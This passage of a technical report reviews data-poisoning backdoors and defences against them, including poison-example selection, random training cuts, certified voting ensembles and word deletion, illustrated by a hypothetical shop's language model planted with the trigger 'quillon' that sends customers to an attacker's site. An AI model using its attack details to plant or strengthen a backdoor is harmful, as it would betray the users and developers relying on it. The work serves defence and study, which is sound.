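An attacker can make a backdoor more effective by choosing which examples to poison. Zhu and colleagues selected images on which the backdoor is hard to learn, reasoning that a model that learns it from these images will easily apply it to others. At a poisoning rate of 0.216%, this raised the ASR of the ten-class attack from 0.9% to 37%. Kirci and Gursoy chose texts that another model was least likely to label correctly, so that the model trained on them would associate the label with the trigger. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all with 2% poison, this raised the average ASR from 42% to 68%.

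Randomly dropping data can't undo the advantage an attacker gains by choosing strong poisoned examples, because the remaining poisoned examples are a random sample of strong ones. A developer who relied on thresholds from experiments with poisoned examples chosen at random would therefore underestimate what a careful attacker can do with those that remain.

Even without such methods, Wu and colleagues note, ASR often fluctuates a lot when researchers repeat an attack with a different random choice of images to poison. In their tests, the selection method made a clear difference at a poison rate of 1% but little at 10%. Two random cuts that leave the same small number of poisoned examples could therefore have quite different results, depending on which examples remain.

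### Thinner poison and a second defence

Reducing the number of poisoned examples might make another defence more effective, even if it doesn't stop an attack by itself. The strongest hint of this comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave their backdoored models further training with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is processing. With 2% of the original data poisoned (2,000 examples), the phishing attack against Qwen2-7B still succeeded 100% of the time after StruQ. With 0.1% poisoned (100 examples), StruQ cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to about 7%.

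A higher poison rate doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. Wu and colleagues tested several defences that fine-tune a backdoored image classifier on a small set of clean images. As the poison rate went up, the attack success rate after these defences first rose and then fell sharply, so in some cases a heavily poisoned model was easier to repair than a moderately poisoned one. For one attack, they compared models trained at poison rates of 5% and 10%. The 10% model had learned the clean images less well, with an accuracy of 92% on those used for the repair, against 99% for the 5% model. They suggest that fine-tuning therefore changed the 10% model more, which disrupted the backdoor.

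Both papers kept the total amount of data fixed, so the poisoning rate changed along with the number of poisoned examples. Randomly dropping data before applying StruQ could work better than either alone if the ease of repair depends on the number, but dropping data would add nothing if it depends on the rate.

### Testing a random subset directly

None of the experiments in this section trained a model on a random subset of a poisoned dataset and compared its ASR with that of a model trained on the full set. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, did draw 8,000 training images at random from larger datasets, but they added the poison afterwards, so the draw had no poison to remove. Simple models were vulnerable too. With 400 of the 8,000 images poisoned, ASR was between 96.7% and 100% for logistic regression, a linear support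 vector machine and a random forest, three standard methods that don't use neural networks.

The test by Draganov and colleagues in the previous section was direct, but it removed only 10% of the data from datasets that were poisoned throughout, and their attack has no rare trigger.

A better test would use random subsets of one poisoned dataset, keeping, say, 50%, 20% and 10% of it, with several draws for each size. Comparison runs would remove the same number of poisoned examples but keep all the clean data, or remove only clean data. This would separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Some runs would also need to keep the number of updates fixed while others let it shrink with the data, since a model that makes more passes over a small subset may learn the backdoor from fewer examples.

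## What does a random cut of the training set cost on clean inputs?

A random cut large enough to threaten a backdoor also discards most of the clean data. Researchers have often measured how that loss affects a model, usually because they want to train faster on a well-chosen part of a dataset and use a random part of the same size as a baseline. Nobody poisoned these datasets, so the results show how a random cut affects performance on clean inputs but not how it affects an attack.

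### Image classifiers trained on a random fraction

The table gives accuracy figures from *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025), measured on ordinary test images after one-off random cuts of three standard datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

| Share kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
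|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| 70% | 94.3% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| 30% | 90.9% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 44.8% | 52.3% |

Randomly dropping training images lowers accuracy on clean inputs slowly at first, then faster as fewer images remain. On CIFAR-10, dropping 25,000 images lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while going from 10,000 images to 5,000 lowers it by a further 9 points.

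Other benchmarks mostly agree. *DeepCore* (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022) reports 93.3% accuracy with half of CIFAR-10, 75.7% with a tenth, 64.5% with a twentieth and 36.7% with a hundredth. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) reports 80.2% with a tenth. The figures for CIFAR-100 agree less closely. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) reports 69.7% after a 70% cut, over 4 points higher than in the table. Accuracy also varies more between runs after deep cuts. Across five runs by Guo and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.2 points with half the data and 2 points with a tenth. They drew the same number of images from every class, but this differs little from a purely random cut at these sizes. A purely random tenth of CIFAR-10 would contain about 500 images per class, give or take 21.

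According to *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing training subsets, a model's error typically falls as a power of the dataset's size. In the CIFAR-10 column, error grows faster than a single power law predicts as the training set shrinks. Halving the full set multiplies the error by 1.47 (from 4.5% to 6.6%), and going from 20% to 10% of the images multiplies it by 1.75. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues trained for 200 passes, so a model with a tenth of the images made only about a tenth of the updates. More passes might recover some accuracy.

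Part of the lost accuracy comes from choosing examples at random. The best method in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* reached 94.7% on half of CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on a tenth, which is 1.3 and 10.1 points better than random. But EL2N, a score that favours the examples a partly trained model gets most wrong, led to only 30.3% accuracy with a tenth of the data, against 79.0% for random. Random cuts also beat the scoring methods at the smallest sizes in *Data Pruning* (2026), probably because so small a set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples. In the same paper, when many labels were wrong, EL2N tended to remove the mislabelled examples last. Pruning with such a score could therefore raise the poison rate in a dirty-label attack, if the poisoned examples were as hard for the model as ordinary mislabelled ones.

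### A scaling law for language models

For language models, the cost of a cut can be estimated from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models, and it has the form

L = E + A/S^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss per token on new text, S is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Keeping a fraction q of the data changes B/D^β to B/(qD)^β, which multiplies this term by q^(−β) and does not change the other two terms.

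Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more precise value of 0.2849 in the original paper's source files, but showed that it was also wrong because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the error. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated β at 0.3658, with a standard error of 0.02.

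The next table applies both fits to a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The last two columns convert the higher loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

| Share kept | Factor, β = 0.28 | Factor, β = 0.3658 | Rise in perplexity, original fit | Rise in perplexity, new fit |
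|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.29 | 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1.57 | 1.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.91 | 2.32 | 24% | 20% |
| 2% | 2.99 | 4.18 | 60% | 56% |

With the new exponent, each cut increases the data-limited part of the loss by a larger factor, but the total increase in loss is slightly smaller because that part starts out smaller (0.14 out of 2.10 under the new fit, against 0.23 out of 2.07 under the old one). By the new fit, dropping half the data does about as much harm as using a model half the size, and dropping 80% about as much as using one a fifth of the size.

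The bottom row is probably too optimistic. A 98% cut leaves this model with 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when data is that scarce. They excluded five runs with ratios below 0.4, which had unusually high losses. The formula's shape is also questionable. *Skaling* (2026) reports that, in one large collection of runs, a rival formula in which model size and data size interact had less than half the error when extrapolating to other amounts of data.

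Direct measurements are few and noisy. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on about 3 billion tokens of web text, with and without random cuts. Perplexity on a separate collection of text was 90.2 with all the data, 93.4 with 20% dropped, 99.9 with 30% dropped and 93.7 with 40% dropped. The new fit would predict a rise of about 10% for the 30% cut, close to the measured 11%, but 16% for the 40% cut, far above the measured 4%. Since dropping more data at random shouldn't help, chance differences between runs must be about as large as the effect of the cuts.

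### When the discarded data is redundant

A random cut does little harm to performance on clean inputs if the model can learn the same things from the remaining data. If a training set contains ten copies of a document, dropping half the data at random removes all ten only about once in a thousand cuts, whether the document is clean or poisoned.

Models can do without much of the text on the web. In *When Less is More* (2023), models trained on half of a pretraining dataset had about 1% better perplexity than models trained on all of it. But that half was chosen by removing the text that another model predicted best and worst. Random cuts did worse than this method at every size, presumably because they keep useful and useless text in their original proportions.

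General-purpose fine-tuning sets also tend to be larger than necessary. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* pruned a mixture of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Fine-tuned on a carefully chosen 5% of them, the model scored 51.8% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. With 1%, it scored 50.2%.

Choosing fine-tuning examples at random might not be much worse than using a selection method. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared methods for picking 10,000 examples from large fine-tuning sets, and none consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point. *Chasing Random* (2024) adds that selection often takes more computation than fine-tuning on everything. But in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), which used pools of millions of examples, a method called RDS did better than random selection,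 though many others did worse.

This offers the shop little reassurance, because its whole training set is 10,000 pairs, the size to which *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* reduced much larger ones. Also, a language model has probably learned much of the material in MMLU during pretraining, but it can learn the shop's delivery times only from the shop's own data.

With small training sets, the accuracy lost to a random cut depends heavily on the task. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports results on six datasets as the training data is randomly reduced from 30% of the full set to 5%. Accuracy fell from 57% to 32% on CIFAR-10, with a much weaker set-up than in the benchmarks above, and from 87% to 79% on Nomao, which has only two classes.

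### Rare classes and rare facts

Average accuracy can hide large losses on uncommon inputs. Suppose 200 of the shop's products each appear in five training pairs. If the shop drops half its data at random, about six of those products will disappear from the training set. If it drops 80%, about 66 will. The 200 products account for only a tenth of the data, so a test of typical questions might barely show the loss, but customers who ask about the missing products will get poor answers.

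Such losses matter because a language model needs several examples of a fact to learn it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many pretraining documents relate to it, and that the relationship is causal. An 80% cut leaves a fact found in 1,000 documents with about 200, which may well be enough. A fact found in five documents keeps one on average, and has a 33% chance of losing all five. The paper also found that letting a model look up documents when it answers reduces its dependence on the training data, so the shop could keep its rarer product details in a searchable database.

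The closest evidence on whether random cuts hurt rare groups more is about difficult classes, not rare ones. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tracked the accuracy of an image classifier's worst class as training data was removed. With ordinary cutting methods, including plain random cuts, worst-class accuracy was generally highest with 80% to 90% of the data left, so a mild cut did not harm the worst class, but deeper cuts did. The classes in these datasets were all the same size. The paper also included a test with unequal classes, the largest up to 20 times the size of the smallest, but that test compared the paper's own method with EL2N, not with plain random cuts.

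They also analysed a simple case with two classes, one more spread out than the other and so harder to recognise. A classifier that minimises the average error gets 12.1% of the harder class wrong and 4.8% of the easier one. A random cut keeps the two classes in proportion, so as long as plenty of data remains, the classifier draws the line between them in about the same place, and the gap in error rates stays about the same. The extra harm to rare groups should appear only once a group has too few examples left to learn from.

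A developer can reduce the damage by setting a quota for each class and cutting examples at random within the class. Vysogorets and colleagues kept more examples of the classes that a first model got wrong most often. When they halved CIFAR-100 this way, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. They did not test poisoned data. Quotas would also keep more of any poison in the favoured classes, so an attacker could choose to place it there.

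Within a class, the cut is still random, so it is as likely to drop examples of rare knowledge as poisoned examples. A cut that reliably removes a backdoor will therefore also put at risk much of the genuine knowledge that is about as rare.

### Mild cuts and deep cuts

CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison of the accuracy lost and the protection gained, because Zhu and colleagues used it for the patch attack described in the previous section. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 432 images and only the number of poisoned images matters. Dropping half the data would lower the attack success rate from 89% to 82% and clean accuracy by about 2 points. To get down to 54 poisoned images, at which point the attack almost always fails, the developer would have to keep only an eighth of the data, and clean accuracy would be between 79% and 88%. A mild cut is worthwhile only against an attack that was barely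 strong enough to begin with. If the attacker had poisoned only 108 images, dropping half the data would lower the success rate from 63% to 2%, with the same 2-point loss of clean accuracy.

In pretraining, cutting 500 poisoned documents to 100 means dropping 80% of the data, which by the scaling law raises perplexity by 12% to 14% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer can undo much of that increase by training on the remaining data more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. By the new fit, a single pass over the smaller set would have raised the loss by about 5%. The benefit of repetition fades quickly after about 16 passes, so it can't make up for the deepest cuts. Repeating the data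 also repeats any poison that survived, which may bring back the backdoor.

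## Can many small random subsets and a vote guarantee a prediction?

Randomly dropping enough data to remove all the poison usually leaves too little clean data to train a good model. A developer can partly get around this by drawing many small random subsets, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. If poison is rare and the subsets are small, most of the models never train on any of it, and they can outvote the rest.

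Statisticians know this method as bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, and have long used it to make predictions more stable. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also yields certificates. For a given input, a certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to poison before the winning answer could change.

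### How large a lead the winner needs

Suppose a training set has N examples, and the developer draws k of them at random for each model, putting each example back before the next draw. If M of the N examples are poisoned, each draw misses them with probability 1 − M/N. The draws are independent, so a subset contains no poison with probability (1 − M/N)^k.

Call this chance c, and let an answer's vote share be the fraction of all possible subsets whose models would give that answer to a particular input. Now compare the training set before and after an attacker alters M examples. A fraction c of the subsets contain none of those examples, so their models are the same in both cases and vote the same way. The proof makes no assumption about the other models, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which all of them voted for the leading answer before the attack and for the runner-up afterwards.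 The leader would then lose 1 − c and the runner-up would gain 1 − c. The leader is therefore certain to stay ahead if the original gap between the two vote shares is larger than

2[1 − (1 − M/N)^k]

Apart from two tiny rounding terms, Jia and colleagues' theorem reduces to this condition when the attacker only alters existing examples. They also showed that nobody can improve on the theorem without making assumptions about how the models learn.

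A developer never sees the clean training set, but she can measure the gap on the set she has, which may be poisoned. The condition covers changes from poisoned to clean as well as from clean to poisoned. If the gap is large enough, changing any M examples back to their originals would not change the winning answer, so clean training would have given the same answer.

If 100 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, 82% of random subsets of 100 examples contain no poison. To guarantee the prediction, the leading answer's vote share must then exceed the runner-up's by 0.36, so a 70% to 30% vote would pass. With subsets of 500, only 37% contain no poison, and the required gap is 1.26. Vote shares can't differ by more than 1, so no prediction can be guaranteed, even if every model agrees.

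In general, more than half of the subsets must be free of poison. With 50,000 examples, this limits any certificate to 345 altered examples if each subset contains 100, and to 69 if each contains 500. With 1% of the shop's pairs poisoned, each model could train on at most 68 pairs, almost the same as the 69 at which a single random cut has an even chance of removing all the poison.

The condition is easier to meet if the developer is sure that the attacker only added examples. The clean training set is then her training set minus M examples, and the version of the theorem for deletions requires a gap of only 1 − (1 − M/N)^k. In the example above, this gap is 0.63 for subsets of 500, so subsets of that size could certify some predictions after all. Developers will rarely know this much about the attacker, and the results below allow for any mixture of added, deleted and altered examples.

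### Bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10

No one can train a model on every possible subset, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and used their votes to estimate the vote shares, with a margin for error. The margin was wide enough that the chance of even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. The margin is wider for smaller ensembles (groups of voting models), so they can guarantee less protection. By their formula, if 1,000 models all agree, the developer can count on a vote share of at least 98% for the winner, compared with 83% if 100 models all agree.

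Their main measure was certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote gets right with a certificate covering a stated number of poisoned examples. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used subsets of 100 images and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples. On an easier version with only the digits 1 and 7, they reached 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, where the earlier methods in their comparison certified no test inputs. They calculated these figures from the votes of models trained on clean data, without running an attack, and the figures are lower limits on accuracy under any attack of that size.

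CIFAR-10 is harder because a model learns little about photographs from 100 of them. Jia and colleagues normally used subsets of 500 images, which rules out certificates against more than 69 altered images. They found that larger subsets gave higher accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as poisoning increased.

They could use smaller subsets on CIFAR-10 by starting from Inception-v3, an image model that others had trained on a much larger dataset. This significantly raised certified accuracy, but they had to assume that Inception-v3 was not poisoned. The shop would have to make the same assumption about the language model it fine-tunes, because a certificate about its own pairs doesn't cover a backdoor already in the model.

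How the subsets are drawn matters little. When Chen and colleagues trained models with the three sampling methods described earlier, certified accuracy differed clearly only on the two-digit version of MNIST with subsets of about 10 images. There, it fell to zero at 855 poisoned examples for fixed-size subsets without repeats, 857 with repeats, and 868 when each image had an independent chance of selection. With repeats, the formula gives a limit of 871 for a perfect gap, so the models trained that way must have been nearly unanimous on some images.

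Two other changes helped more. Very small subsets often contain many more images of one class than of another, and models trained on them tend to vote for the more common class. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the classes equally in training. They also tested adding some examples known to be clean to every subset. This raised certified accuracy in all of their experiments, most of all when the random subsets were small.

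### Dividing the data instead of drawing from it

In bagging, a poisoned example can end up in several subsets and so influence several votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by dividing the training set into separate parts, one for each model. A hash function, which turns an example into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each example to a part. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values. The rule must depend only on the example itself, because otherwise one added image could move others into different parts and affect many models.

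An added or removed example can then change only one vote. Suppose 50 models classify an image, with 36 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog". Changing one vote from cat to dog reduces the lead of 26 by two, so 12 added or removed training images cannot overturn the result, while a 13th could produce a tie. Altering an image counts as two changes because it removes one image and adds another. A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are models.

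This certificate is exact, with no margin for statistical error, but training must be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each part and fixed the random numbers used in training. The certificate also holds if an attacker works out the hash rule and spreads the poisoned images over as many parts as possible, because the proof already assumes that each image flips a different vote.

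The table gives their results. The median certificate is the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
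| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that each model loses by training on so little data. On MNIST, 3,000 models are wrong half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time because their mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits. On CIFAR-10, however, using more models reduced the median certificate, because the models became so inaccurate that the correct answer's lead shrank faster than the number of votes grew.

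The CIFAR-10 certificates cover very little poison. In the patch attack described earlier, 54 poisoned images out of 50,000 had almost no effect on an ordinary model, so a certificate against nine poisoned images covers only amounts too small to plant that backdoor. It does cover attacks that no one has invented yet and attacks on a single chosen image, which can succeed with very few examples. But the vote is right only 70% of the time, whereas the single models in the previous section, which had newer designs and were trained on the full dataset, scored about 95%.

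Levine and Feizi obtained much larger certificates by assuming that the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models could then learn from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels had to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. Such a certificate would protect against an attacker who relabels texts that already mention James Bond, but not against one who inserts his own trigger.

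### Combining the two methods

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that ordinary bagging is a weak defence when few models vote. They trained 50 models, each on a random 2% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. On average an image is in one subset, but by chance roughly two dozen images will be in six or more. An attacker who could choose five of those to poison might reach more than half of the models. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by certifying the vote over all possible subsets, where every image appears equally often, but they need many models to estimate that vote.

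Hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues proposed, divides the same training set into separate parts several times, each time with a different hash function. Each example falls in only one part per hash function. The developer can then use overlapping subsets of any size and number while still limiting how many votes one example can affect. With only one hash function, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

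With 50 models and an attacker who could add or remove up to five training examples, hash bagging reached a certified accuracy of 58.6% on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Ordinary bagging with the same number and size of subsets had a certified accuracy of zero on both. Without an attack, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The same paper improved how certified predictions are counted. An attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all test inputs, as someone planting a backdoor does, but the usual method checks each input separately, as if the attacker could poison a different set of examples for each one. Correcting this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.1% to 51.1% against an attacker who can poison up to ten examples. The exact calculation takes too long for large test sets, so the 51.1% figure comes from solving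 it in pieces and is still a lower bound.

Finite Aggregation (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022) also extends the partition approach by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is correct, these partition methods already come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient models. Larger gains would then have to come from models that learn the same task from fewer examples.

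### What the guarantee means for a backdoor

A certificate applies to one input at a time, and that input can contain a trigger. Suppose the shop has an ensemble that sorts customers' questions into categories, and someone sends a question containing the trigger "quillon". If the vote on that exact question has a certificate against 100 poisoned pairs, and the attacker planted no more than 100, the ensemble picks the same category as it would have if the shop had trained it on clean data.

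This does not guarantee that the answer is right. The clean ensemble might also have misclassified the input, perhaps because the trigger confused it. Some triggers work partly without any poison, such as a phrase of praise added to a negative review, or a patch that covers the object in a photograph. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting defences protect against backdoors on the assumption that the attacker would not succeed by adding the trigger to the input of a model trained without poison.

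A certificate for the question without "quillon" also doesn't cover the question with it. The published certified accuracies were measured on ordinary test images. A smaller share of triggered inputs might be certified, because an unfamiliar word or patch may make even the clean models disagree, which narrows the gap between the top two answers.

But the developer can calculate a certificate for each query as it arrives, without knowing the trigger. The algorithm Jia and colleagues use gives no answer if it can't establish which class is in the lead. The shop could set a stricter rule and pass a question to a human whenever the certificate covers fewer than, say, 20 poisoned pairs. It would still have to decide how much poison to guard against, since it can't tell from the votes how much there is.

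### The cost in accuracy and computing

Wang and Feizi tested Deep Partition Aggregation on a larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They made each model narrower as the number of models increased, so that the ensemble would need roughly as much computing as one large model. The last column of the table shows the largest possible certificate, calculated by assuming that all the models agree.

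| Models | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

Training the ensemble took less time than training the single model. Each image goes to only one model, so the total number of images processed is the same, and the narrower models process them faster. Answering queries took longer because every model classifies every query, and some parts of the models did not shrink enough to compensate.

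The loss of accuracy is the greater problem. Moving from one model to three lowered accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points, and the resulting certificates cover at most one added or removed image out of 1.28 million. The narrower design explains little of this loss, since a single model as narrow as those in the ensemble of four still scored 50.7% when it trained on all the data. Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. If an answer counts as correct when the right class is anywhere in the top 100, the single model scored 97.0% and the ensemble of 16 scored 83.2%.

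Voting also helped less here than on MNIST. With four models, the vote was right 32% of the time and a single model 24%. Wang and Feizi conclude that the individual models need to be reasonably accurate for the ensemble to be accurate. They suggest estimating the largest practical number of models by dividing the training set's size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can find this number of examples with little compute by training a single model on different fractions of the data.

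If the shop needs 2,000 pairs to train an acceptable model, it has enough data for five models, and a unanimous vote would be safe against two added pairs. A guarantee against 100 added pairs requires at least 200 models, each trained on about 50 pairs, and nearly all of them would have to agree. A model probably could not learn the shop's products and delivery rules from 50 examples.

Bagging can require even more models, since Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 for each experiment. With subsets of 100 images, those models together read 100,000 images per pass, less than twice the size of MNIST, so training takes little compute. But every query has to go through all 1,000 models, which is manageable for small image classifiers and much less so for large language models. The shop also can't make its models narrower, as Wang and Feizi did, because it depends on what a large model learned in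 pretraining.

### Protection beyond the certificate

An ensemble often withstands far more poison than its certificate covers, because one poisoned example is usually not enough to control a model. Wang and Feizi measured this with a simple dirty-label backdoor on the same ImageNet images. The trigger was a black square in the centre, either 16 pixels or one pixel wide. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) for one model and for an ensemble of 16.

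| Poisoned images | Large square, 1 model | Large square, 16 models | One pixel, 1 model | One pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The ensemble of 16 can certify predictions against at most eight changes, yet it almost completely stopped the one-pixel backdoor even with 3,843 poisoned images. It did little against the large-square backdoor once there were more than about a hundred poisoned images.

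These results are also relevant to single random cuts, because each of the 16 models trains on effectively a random sixteenth of the data, with the same average poison rate as the whole. Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to what they call poisoning overfitting. When there are few poisoned images, a model can memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger in new images, even at the same poison rate.

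For the one-pixel trigger, the number of poisoned images seems to matter much more than their share of the data. With 3,843 poisoned images split across the 16 models, each model has about 240, or 0.3% of its data, and the ensemble's ASR is 2.1%. A single model trained on the full set, with all 3,843 poisoned images and the same 0.3% poison rate, has an ASR of 80.9%. With 384 poisoned images, a single model has an ASR of 0.5% at a tenth of that poison rate.

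The result is different for the large square. With 384 poisoned images in total, each of the 16 models has only about 24, and the attack succeeds 97% of the time. With 32 poisoned images in the full dataset, the attack on the single model succeeds 70% of the time. Clean data therefore seems to have diluted the poison in the full dataset, as it did in some of the earlier experiments.

But the voting may account for part of the difference. The ensemble's individual models were right only 11% of the time, so their votes on a typical image would be scattered over many of the 1,000 classes, and a few models that agree on the attacker's class could win. The published figures are for the whole ensemble, so they don't show how often the trigger worked on each model. The models were also narrower than the single model and trained for fewer updates, which could have made the backdoor harder to learn.

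### Voting on text

Voting works when the models choose from a fixed list of answers. The shop's model writes free text, and two good responses to a question about delivery times will rarely match word for word. The shop could instead have the models vote on a narrower decision, such as which of 20 standard replies to send or whether a response should contain a link, but the certificate would cover only that decision.

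TextGuard, a defence for text classifiers, divides the words of each text among the models instead of giving whole texts to different models. If "quillon" always goes to the same model, the others never receive it, either in training or in a customer's question. A one-word trigger can then directly affect only one vote, however many examples the attacker poisons.

The false labels are harder to contain. In a dirty-label attack, every model trains on its share of each poisoned text with the attacker's label, even though most of these shares don't contain the trigger. A guarantee against dirty-label attacks, unlike one against clean-label attacks, therefore has to account for the effect of wrong labels on all the models, as well as the one vote that the trigger can affect.

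### Why a single subset has no certificate

Training a single model on one random subset gives none of these guarantees, even if the subset is the same size. With 100 poisoned examples out of 50,000, a random subset of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no poison. In the other 18% of cases, the proof doesn't limit what the model will do. An ensemble can tolerate that 18% because the clean models outvote the poisoned ones.

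The certificate also applies to the winning answer, not to the answer of any particular model. If the top two answers get 70% and 30% of the vote, the winner is safe in this example, but three out of ten models would still give the other answer, and a single model might be one of them with or without poison.

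## Does dropping tokens or image patches during training stop a trigger from being learned?

The methods described so far remove whole training examples or divide them among several models. A developer can instead keep all the examples and drop parts of each one. With text, the developer can delete words from the input, which sometimes removes the trigger, or leave tokens out of the loss, which leaves the trigger in the input.

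### Deleting words from the prompts

Suppose the shop deletes each word of its training prompts with probability p. A single "quillon" then survives, on average, in a share q = 1 − p of the 100 poisoned prompts. The attacker can raise that share by repeating the word in each prompt, since one surviving copy is enough. A trigger that works only as a complete phrase is less likely to survive, because every word must remain. The numbers in the table are calculated expectations, not measurements.

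| Words deleted | Poisoned prompts that keep a one-word trigger | That keep at least one of three copies | That keep a whole three-word phrase | Ten-word questions left whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | almost 100 | 73 | 35% |
| 20% | 80 | 99 | 51 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 88 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20 | 49 | 1 | almost none |

A partly deleted phrase can still be useful to the attacker. When the shop deletes half the words, 88 of the 100 prompts keep at least one word of the three-word phrase, and if those words are rare, the model may learn to respond to each one separately. It may also learn to respond to pieces of "quillon" if the shop deletes tokens instead of words.

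Deletion also leaves the link between trigger and response intact. With half the words gone, about 50 prompts still contain "quillon", and all of them still lead to the attacker's website. The other 50 still lead there without the trigger. They make up 0.5% of all the prompts without "quillon", so a model that reproduced this frequency would send about one in 200 ordinary customers to the attacker's website, a side effect that a clean-label attack doesn't have.

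Word deletion has one advantage over dropping whole examples, in that it lowers the poison rate as well as the number of triggered prompts. Deleting half the words leaves about 50 triggered prompts among 10,000, so both fall by half. That would help against attacks that depend on the rate. But if the shop's backdoor behaved like the one Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, their fitted formula would still give an attack success rate (ASR) of 86% with 50 triggered prompts, and 55% with the 20 that remain after deleting 80% of the words. The formula also treats the prompts that lost their trigger as clean data, which they are not in a dirty-label attack.

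Developers who delete words during training usually choose them at random again on every pass. Very little poison is then left out of training entirely, as is also the case when whole examples are dropped and the choice is redrawn each pass. If half the words are deleted on each of ten passes, almost every poisoned prompt still appears with the trigger "quillon" at least once, and on average about five times instead of ten.

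Deleting tokens might disrupt the backdoor more than ordinary learning. A favourable film review usually contains several words of praise, so it still reads as favourable when one is deleted, whereas a one-word trigger disappears entirely. However, the attacker can repeat the trigger so that a copy can survive, and the shop's own data includes many examples that depend on a single word. A question about the delivery time of a particular lamp is useless for training if "lamp" is deleted.

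### Leaving tokens out of the loss

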